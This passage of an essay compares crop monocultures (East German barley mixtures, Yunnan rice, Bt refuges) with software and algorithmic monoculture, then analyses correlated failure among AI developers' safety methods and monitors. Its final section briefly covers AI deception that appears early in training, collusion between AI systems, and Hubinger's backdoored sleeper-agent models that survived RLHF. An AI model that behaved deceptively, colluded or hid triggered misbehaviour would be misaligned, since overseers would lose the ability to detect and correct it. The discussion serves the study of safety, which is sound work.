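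This national policy had no control group, so other changes in the 1980s could have contributed to the decline in mildew. But neighbouring countries that grew pure stands did not see the same decline, so good weather is an unlikely explanation. Yields stayed high. Breeders had released only varieties of high malting quality and matched them carefully, and brewers in Western Europe bought much of the crop.

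The mixtures used 19 cultivars in eight combinations, but many had the same resistance genes, so the mixtures were less diverse than they looked. The programme still worked until German reunification ended it. Farmers then went back to pure stands and used far more fungicide, and Wolfe thought they had become too dependent on a single resistance gene, *Mlo*.

### Rice in Yunnan, 1998 and 1999

Farmers in Yunnan, China, grow glutinous (sticky) rice, which sells well but is very susceptible to rice blast, a fungal disease. They also grow hybrid rice, which resists blast much better. In 1997 Zhu Youyong of Yunnan Agricultural University and his colleagues tried planting different varieties in neighbouring plots of about 0.07 hectares each, but the plots of susceptible rice still became badly diseased.

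Farmers in a nearby village changed the design by planting single rows of glutinous rice between groups of four rows of hybrid rice, as some people in the area had done since about 1983. The results were so good that the researchers adopted the pattern for a much larger trial, which *Exploiting Biodiversity for Sustainable Pest Management* (Mew, Borromeo and Hardy, 2001) describes in detail.

In 1998 the farmers of five townships planted mixtures in all their rice fields, which covered 812 hectares. At each of 15 sites, the researchers divided a field into three plots: the local mixture, the glutinous variety alone and the hybrid alone. In 1999 they expanded the trial to ten townships and 3,342 hectares, with 15 sites in each of two counties.

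*Genetic diversity and disease control in rice* reported that, over the two years, blast on the susceptible glutinous varieties was 94 percent less severe in the mixtures than in the pure plots, and that these varieties yielded 89 percent more. The hybrids had little blast to begin with, and mixing reduced it by 1 to 25 percent in 1998 and by an average of 59 percent in 1999.

The gain for the whole field was smaller but still useful. A hectare of mixture produced 826 to 917 kilograms more rice than a hectare of hybrid alone. Farmers had added the glutinous rows between the usual hybrid rows, so the mixture also had more plants per hectare, and less blast cannot account for all of the extra rice. ECHOcommunity, which summarised the trial for agricultural development workers, adds that the taller glutinous plants may have caught more light, and that not every pair of varieties controlled blast.

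Later trials also found a substantial effect, though usually a smaller one. *Rice blast control drives yield benefits from variety mixture in rice* (Song, 2024) pooled 1,255 observations of disease from 38 publications. Mixing reduced the odds of disease by 68 percent on average, by 80 percent in glutinous rice and by 34 percent in hybrids. The odds are the number of diseased plants divided by the number of healthy ones, so if half the plants would otherwise have been diseased, a 68 percent cut leaves about 24 percent diseased. Where there was no blast, the hybrid rice in a mixture yielded 8 percent less than a field of hybrid rice alone, although the farmer also had some glutinous rice to sell.

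The size of the Yunnan trial may partly explain its strong result. In a small experiment, spores blow from diseased single-variety plots into the neighboring mixture and hide the benefit of mixing. When every farm in a township grows mixtures, few spores arrive from outside. Mundt, who worked on the Yunnan trial, also warns that successes such as this one and East Germany's become widely known, while researchers may never publish failures.

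### Diseases that mixtures barely affect

A mixture does little to slow disease if most spores land on the plant that released them, because those spores never reach a resistant neighbour. This often happens with bacteria and fungi spread by rain splash, such as those that cause bacterial blight in beans and rice. It is also more likely on large plants and with diseases whose lesions keep growing across the leaf.

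Soil diseases have few chances to spread from plant to plant in a season, so cultivar mixtures usually do little to reduce them. In three published studies of eyespot, a soilborne disease of wheat, the best mixture reduced disease by 13 percent, and several had no significant effect. But sugar beet growers in Michigan reduced a root rot by mixing a highly resistant cultivar into a susceptible one that yielded more.

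Heavy infection from outside can also overwhelm a mixture. In one part of Ecuador, where farmers grow potatoes year-round, so many late blight spores apparently blew in that mixing cultivars made no visible difference. Mixing worked better at a site farther from commercial potato fields. In 1971, some Midwestern farmers planted blends in which half the seed was resistant to race T, which were in effect mixtures. The fungus reproduced fast enough for a mixture to slow it, but the large size of corn plants and the fact that race T was already present across the Corn Belt made the blends less likely to work.

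If all the cultivars in a mixture are partly resistant, the effect on disease is hard to predict. Mundt describes trials on barley scald and a leaf blotch of wheat in which the same mixture had less disease than its components in one year and more in another. *The genetic identity of neighboring plants in intraspecific mixtures modulates disease susceptibility* suggests one possible cause. In controlled conditions with no epidemic, the amount of disease on a wheat or rice plant depended strongly on the genotype of the plant beside it, and some neighbours made rice more susceptible to blast.

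Wheat cultivar mixtures raise yields modestly on average. *Unfolding the potential of wheat cultivar mixtures* combined 32 studies and found that mixtures yielded 3.5 percent more than the average of their components, or 6.2 percent more where disease was severe. *Mix and manage* describes a three-year trial of wheat blast in which individual mixtures without fungicide ranged from 24 percent below their components to 27 percent above, with an average of 2 percent above.

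### How pathogens overcome each method

The fungus in a mixture can also adapt. A simple race attacks only one of the cultivars, but a complex race, which can defeat several resistance genes, can multiply on more of the plants. Most mathematical models predict that complex races will eventually take over. In eastern Germany, mildew that could defeat two of the three most common resistance genes became a larger share of the fungus, but its absolute amount did not increase because the mixtures had reduced mildew so much overall. Complex races were also becoming more common in Czechoslovakia, where farmers did not grow mixtures, so the spores in Germany may have blown in from there.

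ReMIX's *Designing mixtures to suppress airborne pathogens* advises farmers to change the resistance genes in a mixture over time. Many farmers do this unintentionally. Wheat growers in Oregon, for instance, often just add a new cultivar to their existing blend.

A breeder can instead put several resistance genes in one plant, which is called pyramiding, so that a pathogen has to overcome all of them at once. If one spore in a million can overcome the first gene and, independently, one in a million can overcome the second, only one in a trillion can overcome both. The same reasoning makes layers of safeguards attractive to AI developers. In the field, the reasoning fails if other farmers grow cultivars with just one of the genes, because the fungus can then adapt to each gene separately. It also fails if one change in the fungus overcomes both genes, in which case the breeder loses both in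 a single epidemic.

Regional deployment means using different resistance genes in different places along the route a disease travels, so that a race adapted to the crop in one region cannot infect the crop in the next. In 1969, the Iowa pathologist J. Artie Browning and colleagues wrote about using this method against crown rust of oats. Breeders and seed companies have to agree on which genes belong where, and the agreement breaks down if farmers buy a popular cultivar from another region. The crop may still be uniform within each region, so a race that defeats the local gene can spread through all of it. On a smaller scale, British farmers have had tables that sort cereal cultivars by the races that attack them, which help farmers avoid planting cultivars with the same weakness in neighbouring fields.

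Rotation over time relies on retiring a gene before the pathogen has fully adapted to it, or soon afterwards. Growers might hope to use the old gene again later, once the races that defeat it have died out. This would work best if those races were at a disadvantage on plants without the gene, for example because they reproduced more slowly there. Mundt finds very weak evidence that any such disadvantage lasts. A mutation may weaken the fungus at first, but later mutations can make up for it, and the adapted race may still be common when growers reintroduce the old gene.

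Breeders can use resistance genes in mixtures, combine them in one variety or use them one after another, but nobody knows which method makes a given set of genes last longest. Mundt considers the question extremely difficult to test, because an experiment might need very large areas or many years. A gene probably lasts longer in a mixture than in a pure stand, since less of the pathogen meets it, but this does not show that mixtures are better than the other two methods.

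### Refuges for insect-resistant crops

Bt crops contain a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* that makes the plant poisonous to certain insects. Widespread planting favours any insect that survives the poison. To delay the spread of resistance, US farmers have had to plant a refuge of ordinary corn as well. According to DiLeo (2010), both the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and farmers' contracts with Monsanto, the seed company, require refuges. Insects eat part of the refuge, so the farmer loses some yield.

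A refuge keeps susceptible insects alive. Suppose one in a thousand copies of some insect gene confers resistance, and an insect needs two resistant copies to survive on Bt corn. If the insects mate at random, about one in a million has two resistant copies and about one in 500 has one. Without a refuge, the few survivors can only mate with one another, and all their offspring are resistant. With a refuge, they mostly mate with the far more numerous susceptible insects that grew up there. Nearly all the offspring then have only one resistant copy, so the Bt plants kill them.

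Refuges work only if the plants contain enough poison to kill insects with one copy of the resistance gene, and if insects from the refuge mate with those from the Bt crop. The western corn rootworm, a beetle whose larvae eat corn roots, evolved resistance to some Bt corn in Iowa despite the refuge rule. Those plants contained too little poison to kill nearly all the larvae, so the refuge gave less protection than the calculation suggests.

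Another weakness is that farmers may not plant the refuge. A farmer who skips it keeps the extra yield, but the resistant insects that result may spread to everyone's fields. Seed companies have since sold bags with the refuge seed already mixed in, so that farmers are not tempted to leave it out.

### Why most fields are still uniform

The machines and buyers that favour uniform crops also limit which cultivars a farmer can mix. *Crop-Variety Mixtures for Greater Yields and Robustness*, from a Swiss agricultural journal, advises that the varieties in a mixture should differ only slightly in their main agronomic traits. In Switzerland in the 1990s, the price of wheat depended on its quality, and the top class contained so few varieties that only one good combination was available. Mixing apple varieties is even harder, because shops sell apples by variety.

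Mundt thinks people often exaggerate these difficulties. Harvesting machines can cope with considerable differences in height, and mills usually receive grain from many varieties already mixed. In the early 2000s, farmers grew mixtures on 13 percent of Oregon's winter wheat land and on 18 percent of the land planted with Washington State's main type of winter wheat, with no apparent trouble selling the crop. Some large growers cared more about steady yields from year to year than about the average yield.

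Denmark allowed mixtures but did not require them. Seed companies could sell spring barley mixtures from 1979, provided that each had at least four varieties with at least three different sources of mildew resistance. Mixtures covered between 6 and 15 percent of the spring barley land from 1980 to 1997, compared with 92 percent in East Germany. Danish maltsters continued to use only barley from pure stands. Seed companies met the rule for each mixture, but the mixtures were similar to one another. Of the 49 approved for 1997, three-quarters included a variety with the *Mlo* gene and 71 percent included the same variety, Lamba.

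Figures on the current concentration of American crops have been scarce since the US Department of Agriculture stopped recording acreage by variety, but regional figures can still show heavy reliance on one cultivar. The wheat cultivar Stephens covered half of Oregon's winter wheat land in 2001, 24 years after its release. It was more genetically varied than a normal wheat cultivar, however, because its breeders had accidentally combined several lines early in its development.

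Part of the benefit of diversity goes to the neighbours. Fewer spores spread from a farm planted with a mixture to the farms around it, but the farmer alone pays for any extra seed, sorting or lost quality. The farmer's own protection also depends on the neighbours, because a mixture works less well when spores keep blowing in from uniform fields. A grower who switches alone may therefore see little benefit, even though everybody would benefit if the whole district switched.

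Governments have dealt with this in different ways. East Germany made mixtures national policy, and the EPA required refuges. From 1992 Switzerland paid farmers 800 francs a hectare to grow cereals without fungicides, insecticides or growth regulators, which gave them a reason to use mixtures for disease control. In Yunnan, officials trained more than 7,000 farmers and advertised the method on local television. Those farmers also had a private reason to take part, since they harvested more, spent less on fungicide and could separate the two kinds of rice by hand. By 2001 the mixtures covered about 100,000 hectares.

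## From crops to software and algorithms: what shared failure does to risk

People who choose software, like farmers who choose seed, usually pick what is cheap and convenient. When everyone makes the same choice, part of the risk falls on others. Computer scientists took up the comparison with biology in the 1990s. Legal scholars, philosophers and other computer scientists later extended it to algorithms that make decisions, such as whom to hire. These writers disagree about how dangerous uniformity is, partly because they have different harms in mind. Some harms occur as soon as one part of a system fails, and others only if every part fails.

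### Hidden differences between identical programs

The Morris worm, which spread across the early internet in 1988, could infect only a few types of machine. In *Building Diverse Computer Systems*, Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley (1997) wrote that they knew of no security system that used diversity as a defence, even though people had noticed the worm's limited range at the time. They took their model from biology, including the vertebrate immune system, which gives each individual its own set of defences.

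Forrest and colleagues also understood that manufacturers wanted identical machines because they behave consistently, run the same applications and are easier to repair. They therefore looked for differences that no user would notice. A programming language leaves many details open, such as exactly where a program keeps its data in memory. Compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions, usually settle these details the same way every time, and Forrest and colleagues proposed settling them at random instead.

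Forrest and colleagues tested the idea on a common attack called a buffer overflow. A vulnerable program sets aside a fixed space for input and does not check that the input fits. The attacker sends too much, and the excess overwrites a nearby stored address that tells the program which instructions to run next. To hit that address, the attacker has to know how far away it is. The researchers changed a compiler so that it added a random 8 to 64 bytes to each larger block of this memory, and a known attack on a Linux printing program stopped working. The two programs they timed ran at almost the same speed as before. But the padding left a second copy of the attacker's code in a predictable place, so an attacker who found another way to redirect the program could still have used it.

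Randomised copies of a program look the same to the user but differ in the detail that the attack depends on, like the plants in a multiline. The corn hybrids of 1970 were almost the reverse, since they differed in height, yield and ripening time but shared the gene that race T exploited.

### The warning about Windows

By the early 2000s most personal computers ran Microsoft's Windows. In 2002 a group of biologists published a letter comparing computer viruses with pathogens. According to ADTmag's *Questioning the Monoculture Argument* (2004), they argued that the dominance of one operating system had made it easier both for people to exchange data and for a virus to find susceptible machines.

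In the report *CyberInsecurity* (2003), Dan Geer, Bruce Schneier, Rebecca Bace and other security specialists argued that most of the world's computers were vulnerable to the same viruses and worms at the same time, and that the only remedy was to avoid a monoculture in operating systems. Geer lost his job as chief technology officer of the consulting company @stake soon afterwards. eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reported that Geer thought the risk was unchanged, but that companies had generally judged a mix of systems too expensive.

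Freedom to Tinker (2004) gives two reasons why a popular product suffers more from viruses, and calls the extra risk the "monoculture penalty". Attackers prefer a common target because they gain more from it. An infection also spreads faster, because more of its attempts reach a machine it can infect. If a worm tries computers at random, nine attempts in ten can succeed when 90 percent of computers run the product it attacks, but only one in twenty can when 5 percent do. Computers that don't run the product slow the worm in the same way that resistant plants slow an epidemic in a mixed field.

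Natural selection can favor pathogens that exploit a widely planted crop, much as attackers prefer widely used software. The huge area planted with Texas-cytoplasm corn gave race T, a strain of fungus, an advantage over every strain that could not exploit it. A column in Communications of the ACM understates this effect when it suggests that the case for diversity may be stronger in computing than in biology because pathogens find their targets at random, while attackers pick the system where an attack will cause the most spectacular damage. Attackers can, however, act much faster than natural selection and study a popular system before deciding how to attack it.

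### Networks that become easier to attack

In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, Schneier (2010) described several flaws in the argument he had helped to make. He objected that diversity costs money and that a company can buy only a little of it. Andean farmers have hundreds of potato varieties, while a company might manage two operating systems or routers from three vendors. Computers also have to share some standards to communicate. His most important objection was that a network is roughly as secure as its weakest component, so a mixed network is open to an attack on any of the systems in it.

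He also thought two systems were little better than one, but that depends on the kind of damage. If a company splits its computers equally between two systems, a worm that destroys every computer running one system leaves the other half working. But if a thief needs to get into only one computer to reach the company's files, the second system gives the thief another set of weaknesses to try.

The US Air Force faced this problem in 2007, when it planned to put nearly identical software on all its desktop computers. Ken Birman and Fred Schneider of Cornell University organised a workshop on the security risks. (Fred Schneider and Bruce Schneier are different people.) Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, sets out the findings, which sort attacks by the weakness they exploit:

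- Configuration attacks exploit mistakes in how someone has set up a machine. A monoculture helps here, because experts can prepare one set-up carefully and install it everywhere. On a network where every machine is different, some will almost certainly have bad settings.
- Technology attacks exploit flaws in the software itself. A monoculture makes these worse, since the same flaw is on every machine.
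- Trust attacks exploit the fact that machines in a group rely on one another. An intruder who controls one machine can use it to reach the rest, and a varied group offers more ways to capture the first one.

The workshop advised going ahead with the standard software but adding differences automatically. Windows Vista already placed parts of the operating system at random locations in memory, the kind of change Forrest and colleagues had proposed ten years earlier. Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, called this combination of standard software and automatic differences a sensible defence, and said the usual warning about monocultures was misleading.

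The participants based their conclusion on the assumption that configuration mistakes were the main weakness at the time, which they had no data to confirm. They also expected attackers to turn to software flaws once the easy mistakes were gone. Randomisation protects against those flaws only with some probability, and when it works, the program usually crashes instead of letting the intruder in, which is a serious drawback for a military network that has to stay in service. Geer did not regard the matter as settled either. In ACM Queue, he later described whether having all computers alike helps or harms security as the most "head-scratching" question.

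Engineers can also arrange diverse programs so that an attacker has to get past all of them at once. *N-Variant Systems* describes running several variants of a program together and watching for differences in their behavior. If two variants keep their data at different addresses, an attack that depends on one address can succeed on one variant, but the other will behave differently and reveal the attack. Knowing how the variants work helps the attacker only if some input exploits one without disturbing the others. In a group of computers that trust one another, by contrast, an attacker needs to compromise only one.

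A security product can itself be the component that many systems share. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, crashed Windows machines around the world without any attack. The month before, according to The New Republic's *Why the Tech Industry Refuses to Learn From Disastrous Outages*, a CrowdStrike vice-president had told a Washington audience that the industry could no longer tolerate designs with a single point of failure. The product may well have made each machine safer, but it also created a new way for all of them to fail at once.

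### How a shared algorithm can do harm without a shock

Contrary to a common assumption, Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that a monoculture can do worse than a varied system even without a shock such as a fungus, a worm or a bad update. In their hiring model, two firms that both adopt the more accurate shared ranking can make worse hires on average under ordinary conditions.

Suppose, for example, that three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 points to whichever firm hires them. The firms choose in a random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list. A firm's own list puts the best candidate first 57 percent of the time, and the algorithm's list does so 60 percent of the time. These figures come from the Mallows model, one of the ranking models Kleinberg and Raghavan used, in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a list's probability by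 a fixed factor, here 0.5 for the firms and 0.46 for the algorithm. The table gives a firm's average points.

| | Other firm uses its own list | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own list | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. Both therefore adopt it and average 1.236 points each, slightly less than the 1.241 they would have averaged with their own lists. If the algorithm ranks the best candidate last, both firms pass that person over, but if only one firm's own list does so, the other firm still has a good chance of noticing the candidate. The best candidate goes unhired 12.7 percent of the time with the shared algorithm and 11.6 percent with separate lists.

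Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that an algorithm with this effect exists whenever two conditions hold. One is that when two equally accurate lists rank different candidates first, each list's first choice is better on average than its second choice. A firm choosing second then does better with a separate, equally accurate list than with the next name on the shared list. The other is that a firm choosing second gets a better candidate on average if the firm ahead of it used a less accurate list.

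The Mallows model always meets these conditions, but other plausible models do not. In one standard model, sharing makes no difference, and in another with 15 candidates, a firm can do better with its competitor's list than with an equally accurate list of its own. The loss is modest in most of their examples. In one it is about 4 percent, and in a case with three firms, each firm's average falls only from about 0.552 to 0.551. They also constructed cases where good hiring would create value and the shared algorithm destroys it, but these need candidates who cost more than they produce. A small, steady loss could go unnoticed for a long time because no single event would reveal it.

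The closest parallel in AI safety is several teams looking for flaws in the same system. If they all use the best available test, they may find fewer flaws in total than if some used a slightly worse test that misses different flaws.

### One algorithm that combines many

Raghavan later co-wrote a defence of monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) say that a quick comparison with farming should not convince anyone that shared algorithms are bad, and they examine the objections one by one.

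A common objection to shared algorithms is that they shut the same people out everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, so is the number of people without one. With three candidates and two jobs, one candidate must go without. If nobody knows anything about the algorithms in advance, each candidate has a one in three chance of being that person, whether or not the firms share an algorithm. This is a good answer for hiring, but it depends on the fixed number of jobs. Hedden and Raghavan note that film awards have no such limit, since every awards show can choose the same actor. Safety failures are similar in this respect, because one developer's failure does not prevent another's.

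Their main constructive point is that one algorithm can combine many others. They simulated 1,000 job candidates whose true quality varied with a standard deviation of 1, and firms whose estimates of that quality had random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The average quality of hires was highest when all firms used the mean of everyone's estimates, slightly lower when each firm used its own estimate, and lower still when all firms shared a single ordinary estimate.

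Averaging works because independent errors partly cancel. If the error of each estimate has a standard deviation of 0.5, the error of the mean of *k* independent estimates has a standard deviation of 0.5/√*k*, which is 0.22 for five estimates. If the errors of any two estimates have a correlation of 0.5, that figure rises to 0.39, and most of the benefit of averaging is lost. Hedden and Raghavan accept that errors are usually correlated, because algorithms often learn from overlapping data and people share prejudices. They use this to argue against separate algorithms, since correlated errors make them less varied than they appear, but the correlation weakens the combined algorithm just as much.

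A combined algorithm resembles a plant into which breeders have put several resistance genes. Every farmer can grow the same cultivar and still have several defences, provided that breeders found different genes to put in it. The algorithm likewise needs different judgements to combine. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that collecting these might be impractical, since a firm that has to ask every hiring manager for an opinion saves little by having an algorithm.

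Hedden and Raghavan think the strongest objection to monoculture is that it may discourage exploration. In another simulation, people repeatedly chose between two options and always took the one with the better record so far. If everyone shared the same record, a run of bad luck could make them all abandon the better option and never discover their mistake. Several groups with separate records were more likely to gather enough evidence to identify the better option. Something similar happened in the banana trade when United Fruit shelved the Cavendish types it had tested in the 1920s and gathered little new evidence about them for decades, although the main reason was that the fruit bruised, not bad luck. Hedden and Raghavan add that a shared system can explore deliberately, as search engines do when they show some users a result that looks second-best.

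They also say that competition limits the damage, since a firm profits from finding good candidates whom everyone else overlooks. In one general model they cite, firms that choose freely whether to share an algorithm still achieve at least half the value they could have achieved together. AI developers have a weaker incentive of this kind to catch rare failures, because much of the benefit goes to people who are not their customers.

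### Five developers with the same individual risk

Suppose five AI developers each have a 0.1 probability of a serious safety failure over some period. If their failures are independent, the chance that none fails is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so the chance that at least one fails is about 0.41. The chance that all five fail is 0.1⁵, or 0.00001.

Now suppose that one shared cause, such as a flaw in a test that all five rely on, determines whether they fail. Then either all of them fail or none does, so the chance that at least one fails and the chance that all five fail are both 0.1.

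Real cases fall somewhere between these extremes. A simple way to represent them is to say that, with probability *s*, the shared cause decides the outcome for everyone, and otherwise the developers fail independently. For *n* developers with individual risk *p*:

P(at least one fails) = *sp* + (1 − *s*)[1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ]

P(all fail) = *sp* + (1 − *s*)*p*ⁿ

In this model *s* is also the correlation between any two developers' failures. The table includes the half-shared case, where *s* is 0.5.

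| | Independent | Half shared | Fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one developer fails | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| All five fail | 0.00001 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Expected number of failures | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected square of the number of failures | 0.7 | 1.6 | 2.5 |

The expected number of failures is five times 0.1, or 0.5, regardless of correlation. Correlation only changes how the failures cluster. With a fully shared cause, failures occur on fewer occasions, but all five fail each time.

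The half-shared figures hardly depend on the details of the model. Suppose instead that either a shared flaw or a flaw of its own can make a developer fail, that the two are equally likely, and that each developer's total risk is still 0.1. Each kind of flaw then has a probability of about 0.051. At least one developer fails with probability 0.27, and all five fail with probability 0.05.

Even a very small shared cause makes it much more likely that all five developers fail. If *s* is only 0.01, that chance rises a hundredfold, from 0.00001 to about 0.001, while the chance that at least one fails stays at 0.41. An engineer who multiplies the failure rates of five safeguards therefore needs to be extremely confident that the safeguards have no shared cause of failure.

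### Three kinds of harm

The total harm from crop failures is mostly the sum of the regional losses. If five regions each have a 10 percent chance of losing their harvest, the expected loss is half of one region's harvest, whether or not they share a weakness. This average may be nearly all that matters for a rich country with stored grain. American shoppers, for example, barely noticed the blight of 1970. But a country that can survive one failed region but not five must also consider the chance of regions failing together. The last row of the table accounts for this by assuming that harm grows with the square of the number of failures, so two failures are four times as bad as one. On that assumption, a fully shared weakness is about three and a half times as harmful as independent ones.

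With other harms, a single failure is enough. Latin America stayed free of tropical race 4 only as long as every country kept it out, and one infected farm in Colombia ended that. An AI disaster could happen the same way. If one company's model gives a terrorist the missing step for making a biological weapon, it doesn't help that four other models refused. If each of the five models has a 0.1 chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 0.41 when they fail independently but only 0.1 when their failures coincide, so the developers are safer as a group if their models fail together. Writers who borrow from agriculture are most likely to get this case wrong, because diversity here creates more separate chances of a disaster. Schneider's workshop described the same problem, in which an intruder needs only one vulnerable machine.

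Some defences fail only if every part fails. Seed banks keep duplicates for this reason. When the war in Syria cut ICARDA off from its seed bank near Aleppo, it could still reach the copies in Svalbard. Five copies in the Aleppo building would have been no safer than one. Five AI monitors form a similar defence if each checks a system's actions and any one of them can stop a dangerous action. Suppose each monitor misses 1 dangerous action in 10. All five will miss the same action 1 time in 100,000 if their failures are independent, but 1 time in 10 if they always fail together.

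Separately built monitors can fail for the same reason if they share training data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* analyses the chance that every one of several models gets the same case wrong. Suppose the models all learn from one dataset of *m* examples, and a rare kind of case makes up a fraction *p* of the world. The chance that the dataset contains no such case is (1 − *p*)ᵐ. For a one-in-a-million case and one million examples, this is about 37 percent, and then none of the models has any evidence about that case. Reducing the chance below 1 percent takes about 4.6 times as much data. Retraining on the same data with a different random starting point helps only when the original mistake came from chance in the training process.

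Any one company's model might help start a disaster, and the public might depend on at least one company having a model sound enough to help contain it. If the models' failures were more correlated, the first danger would be smaller, but there would be a greater chance that no company had a sound enough model.

### When sharing also changes the individual risk

These comparisons hold each developer's risk at 0.1, but people usually share a method because they think it is better. Suppose a shared practice halves the risk to 0.05. If it is also the only cause of failure, there is a 0.05 chance that all five developers fail together, and otherwise none do. This is clearly better than five independent methods when harms add up or when a single failure is enough to cause harm. But a defence that needs only one working part fails when all five parts fail, and that is 5,000 times more likely with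 the shared practice than with independent methods.

A fully shared method with individual risk *r* does better than five independent methods with a risk of 0.1 each under the following conditions:

| Kind of harm | Sharing is better if *r* is below |
|---|---|
| Losses that simply add up | 0.1 |
| Losses that grow with the square of the number of failures | 0.028 |
| Disaster if any one fails | 0.41 |
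| Disaster only if all five fail | 0.00001 |

The last threshold depends heavily on the number of parts. With two independent monitors, the chance that both fail is 0.01, and one very good shared monitor might fail less often than that. Few engineers could show that a single method fails less than once in 100,000 cases, but showing that five methods are independent would be just as hard.

Sharing can also make each developer less safe. Attackers put more effort into breaking a method that protects everybody, which raises *r* above the value measured while the method was rare (the monoculture penalty). But a widely used method also attracts more people to find and repair its flaws, as when experts prepare one standard set-up for every machine. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether defenders can repair a flaw everywhere before attackers exploit it.

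Diversity makes some failures more likely if it puts a weak method into use. Suppose all five developers share a method with a risk of 0.1, and one of them switches to an independent method with a risk of 0.3. The expected number of failures rises from 0.5 to 0.7. The chance of at least one failure rises from 0.1 to 1 − 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.37. But the chance that all five fail drops from 0.1 to 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.03. A weak method can therefore be valuable as an extra monitor even if it would be dangerous as the only safeguard on a powerful system. A developer could avoid some of this trade-off by using the weak method alongside the good one instead of in place of it.

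Belgaid (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation*, calculates when a less accurate model is worth using, in a case that brings the comparison back to farming. Each farm follows one model's fertiliser advice and bears a cost from that model's errors. There is also a collective cost, which grows with the square of the combined error across all the farms. If the best model has an average squared error of *r*₁ and the next best *r*₂, then with many farms it pays to move some of them to the second model when

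λ > (*r*₂ − *r*₁) / (2ρ*r*₁)

Here λ is the weight given to the collective cost relative to the farms' own costs, and ρ is the share of a model's error that affects all its users alike. For example, if the second model's error is 20 percent larger and a quarter of the error affects all users alike, diversity is worthwhile once λ exceeds 0.4.

Belgaid applied the model to five Moroccan cereal systems, choosing among the three most accurate advisory models for each. With average accuracy loss limited to 10 percent, the best mix reduced the total modelled cost by 11 to 42 percent. In that mix, 57 to 92 percent of farms still used the most accurate advisory model. Dividing farms equally among the three exceeded the limit for every crop. Belgaid assumed the values of λ and ρ, setting λ as high as 20, so the reductions are not estimates of real savings.

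The result also depended heavily on whether the models made the same mistakes. When Belgaid assumed a correlation of 0.5 between the models' common errors, the savings fell to between 1 and 16 percent. At 0.95 they almost disappeared, so a farm that switched to the second model would have got worse advice for practically no collective benefit. Similarly, whether AI developers would gain from using different models or methods depends on how often those fail in the same cases, which researchers have begun to measure.

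## What AI developers' safety methods have in common, 2025 to 2026

In 1970 seed companies knew that most of their hybrids had the same cytoplasm, but they did not know that this mattered. Identifying what AI products share is harder, because developers keep much of what goes into them secret, and outsiders often have to infer a shared part from how the products fail. The most plausible candidates are the methods used to train models to behave well, the training data, the models that grade other models, the monitoring of a model's written reasoning, and the outside firms that run safety tests for several developers.

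### Training methods that fail under the same conditions

Most leading models go through the same sequence of training. A model learns to predict text from an enormous collection (pretraining), then imitates good examples of how to respond, and then goes through RLHF or something close to it. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both written in favour of "defence in depth", which means stacking several protections so that one can fail without disaster. Dung and Mai asked whether the available techniques would really fail under different conditions. They compared RLHF with six others:

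- AI feedback: another model replaces or supplements the human raters and follows a written set of rules.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation: a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, in the hope that the stronger model will end up better than its supervisor.
- Debate: two models argue opposite sides of a question and a human judge picks the winner.
- Representation engineering: researchers find patterns of activity inside a model that go with a concept such as honesty, then strengthen or suppress them.
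- Iterated amplification: a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker models, and a stronger model learns from the combined result.
- Scientist AI: a proposed system that explains observations and answers questions but does not pursue goals.

In the table, "yes" means that Dung and Mai think the condition could defeat the technique.

| Condition | RLHF | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Iterated amplification | Scientist AI |
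|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers will not accept the extra cost or lost performance | No | No | No | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes |
| Capability becomes extreme or jumps suddenly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Unclear |
| Deceptive good behaviour appears early in training | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| AI systems collude | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Unclear |
| Training on a narrow task causes bad behaviour in general | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
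| Judging work is no easier than doing it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Good behaviour in training carries over to new situations in a dangerous way | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation have identical columns, and RLHF differs from them only on collusion. These three techniques fit most easily into the usual training sequence, which is why they are cheap and why they share weaknesses. Replacing human ratings with AI ratings is a little like putting new nuclear genes into Texas cytoplasm, because the shared weakness remains.

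Dung and Mai reached these verdicts by reasoning rather than experiment, and they call the analysis exploratory. Their table and text are also inconsistent in places. For example, deception and collusion could defeat iterated amplification according to the text, but not according to the table. A more basic limitation is that the table counts conditions without showing how likely they are. Two techniques that share five very rare conditions could be safer together than two that share one likely condition.

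Some experimental evidence suggests that different techniques can miss the same fault. Dung and Mai cite a 2024 study in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave badly only when the prompt contained a certain trigger. RLHF, fine-tuning on good examples and adversarial training (training on inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour) did not reliably remove this behaviour, even in combination. Because the researchers planted the fault, the study shows that a joint failure is possible but not how often one would arise by accident.

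Two safety techniques can also turn out to be nearly the same. Researchers proposed "unlearning", which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, as a complement to training the model to refuse dangerous requests. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports that later work found the two had much the same effect on the model. A developer who used both would therefore have had roughly one layer of protection instead of two.

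### Training data and shared mistakes

Developers rarely publish their training data, but much of it probably overlaps, since they all need huge amounts of text and the public internet is the obvious source. The concern is that all the datasets could lack the same rare case or contain the same error.

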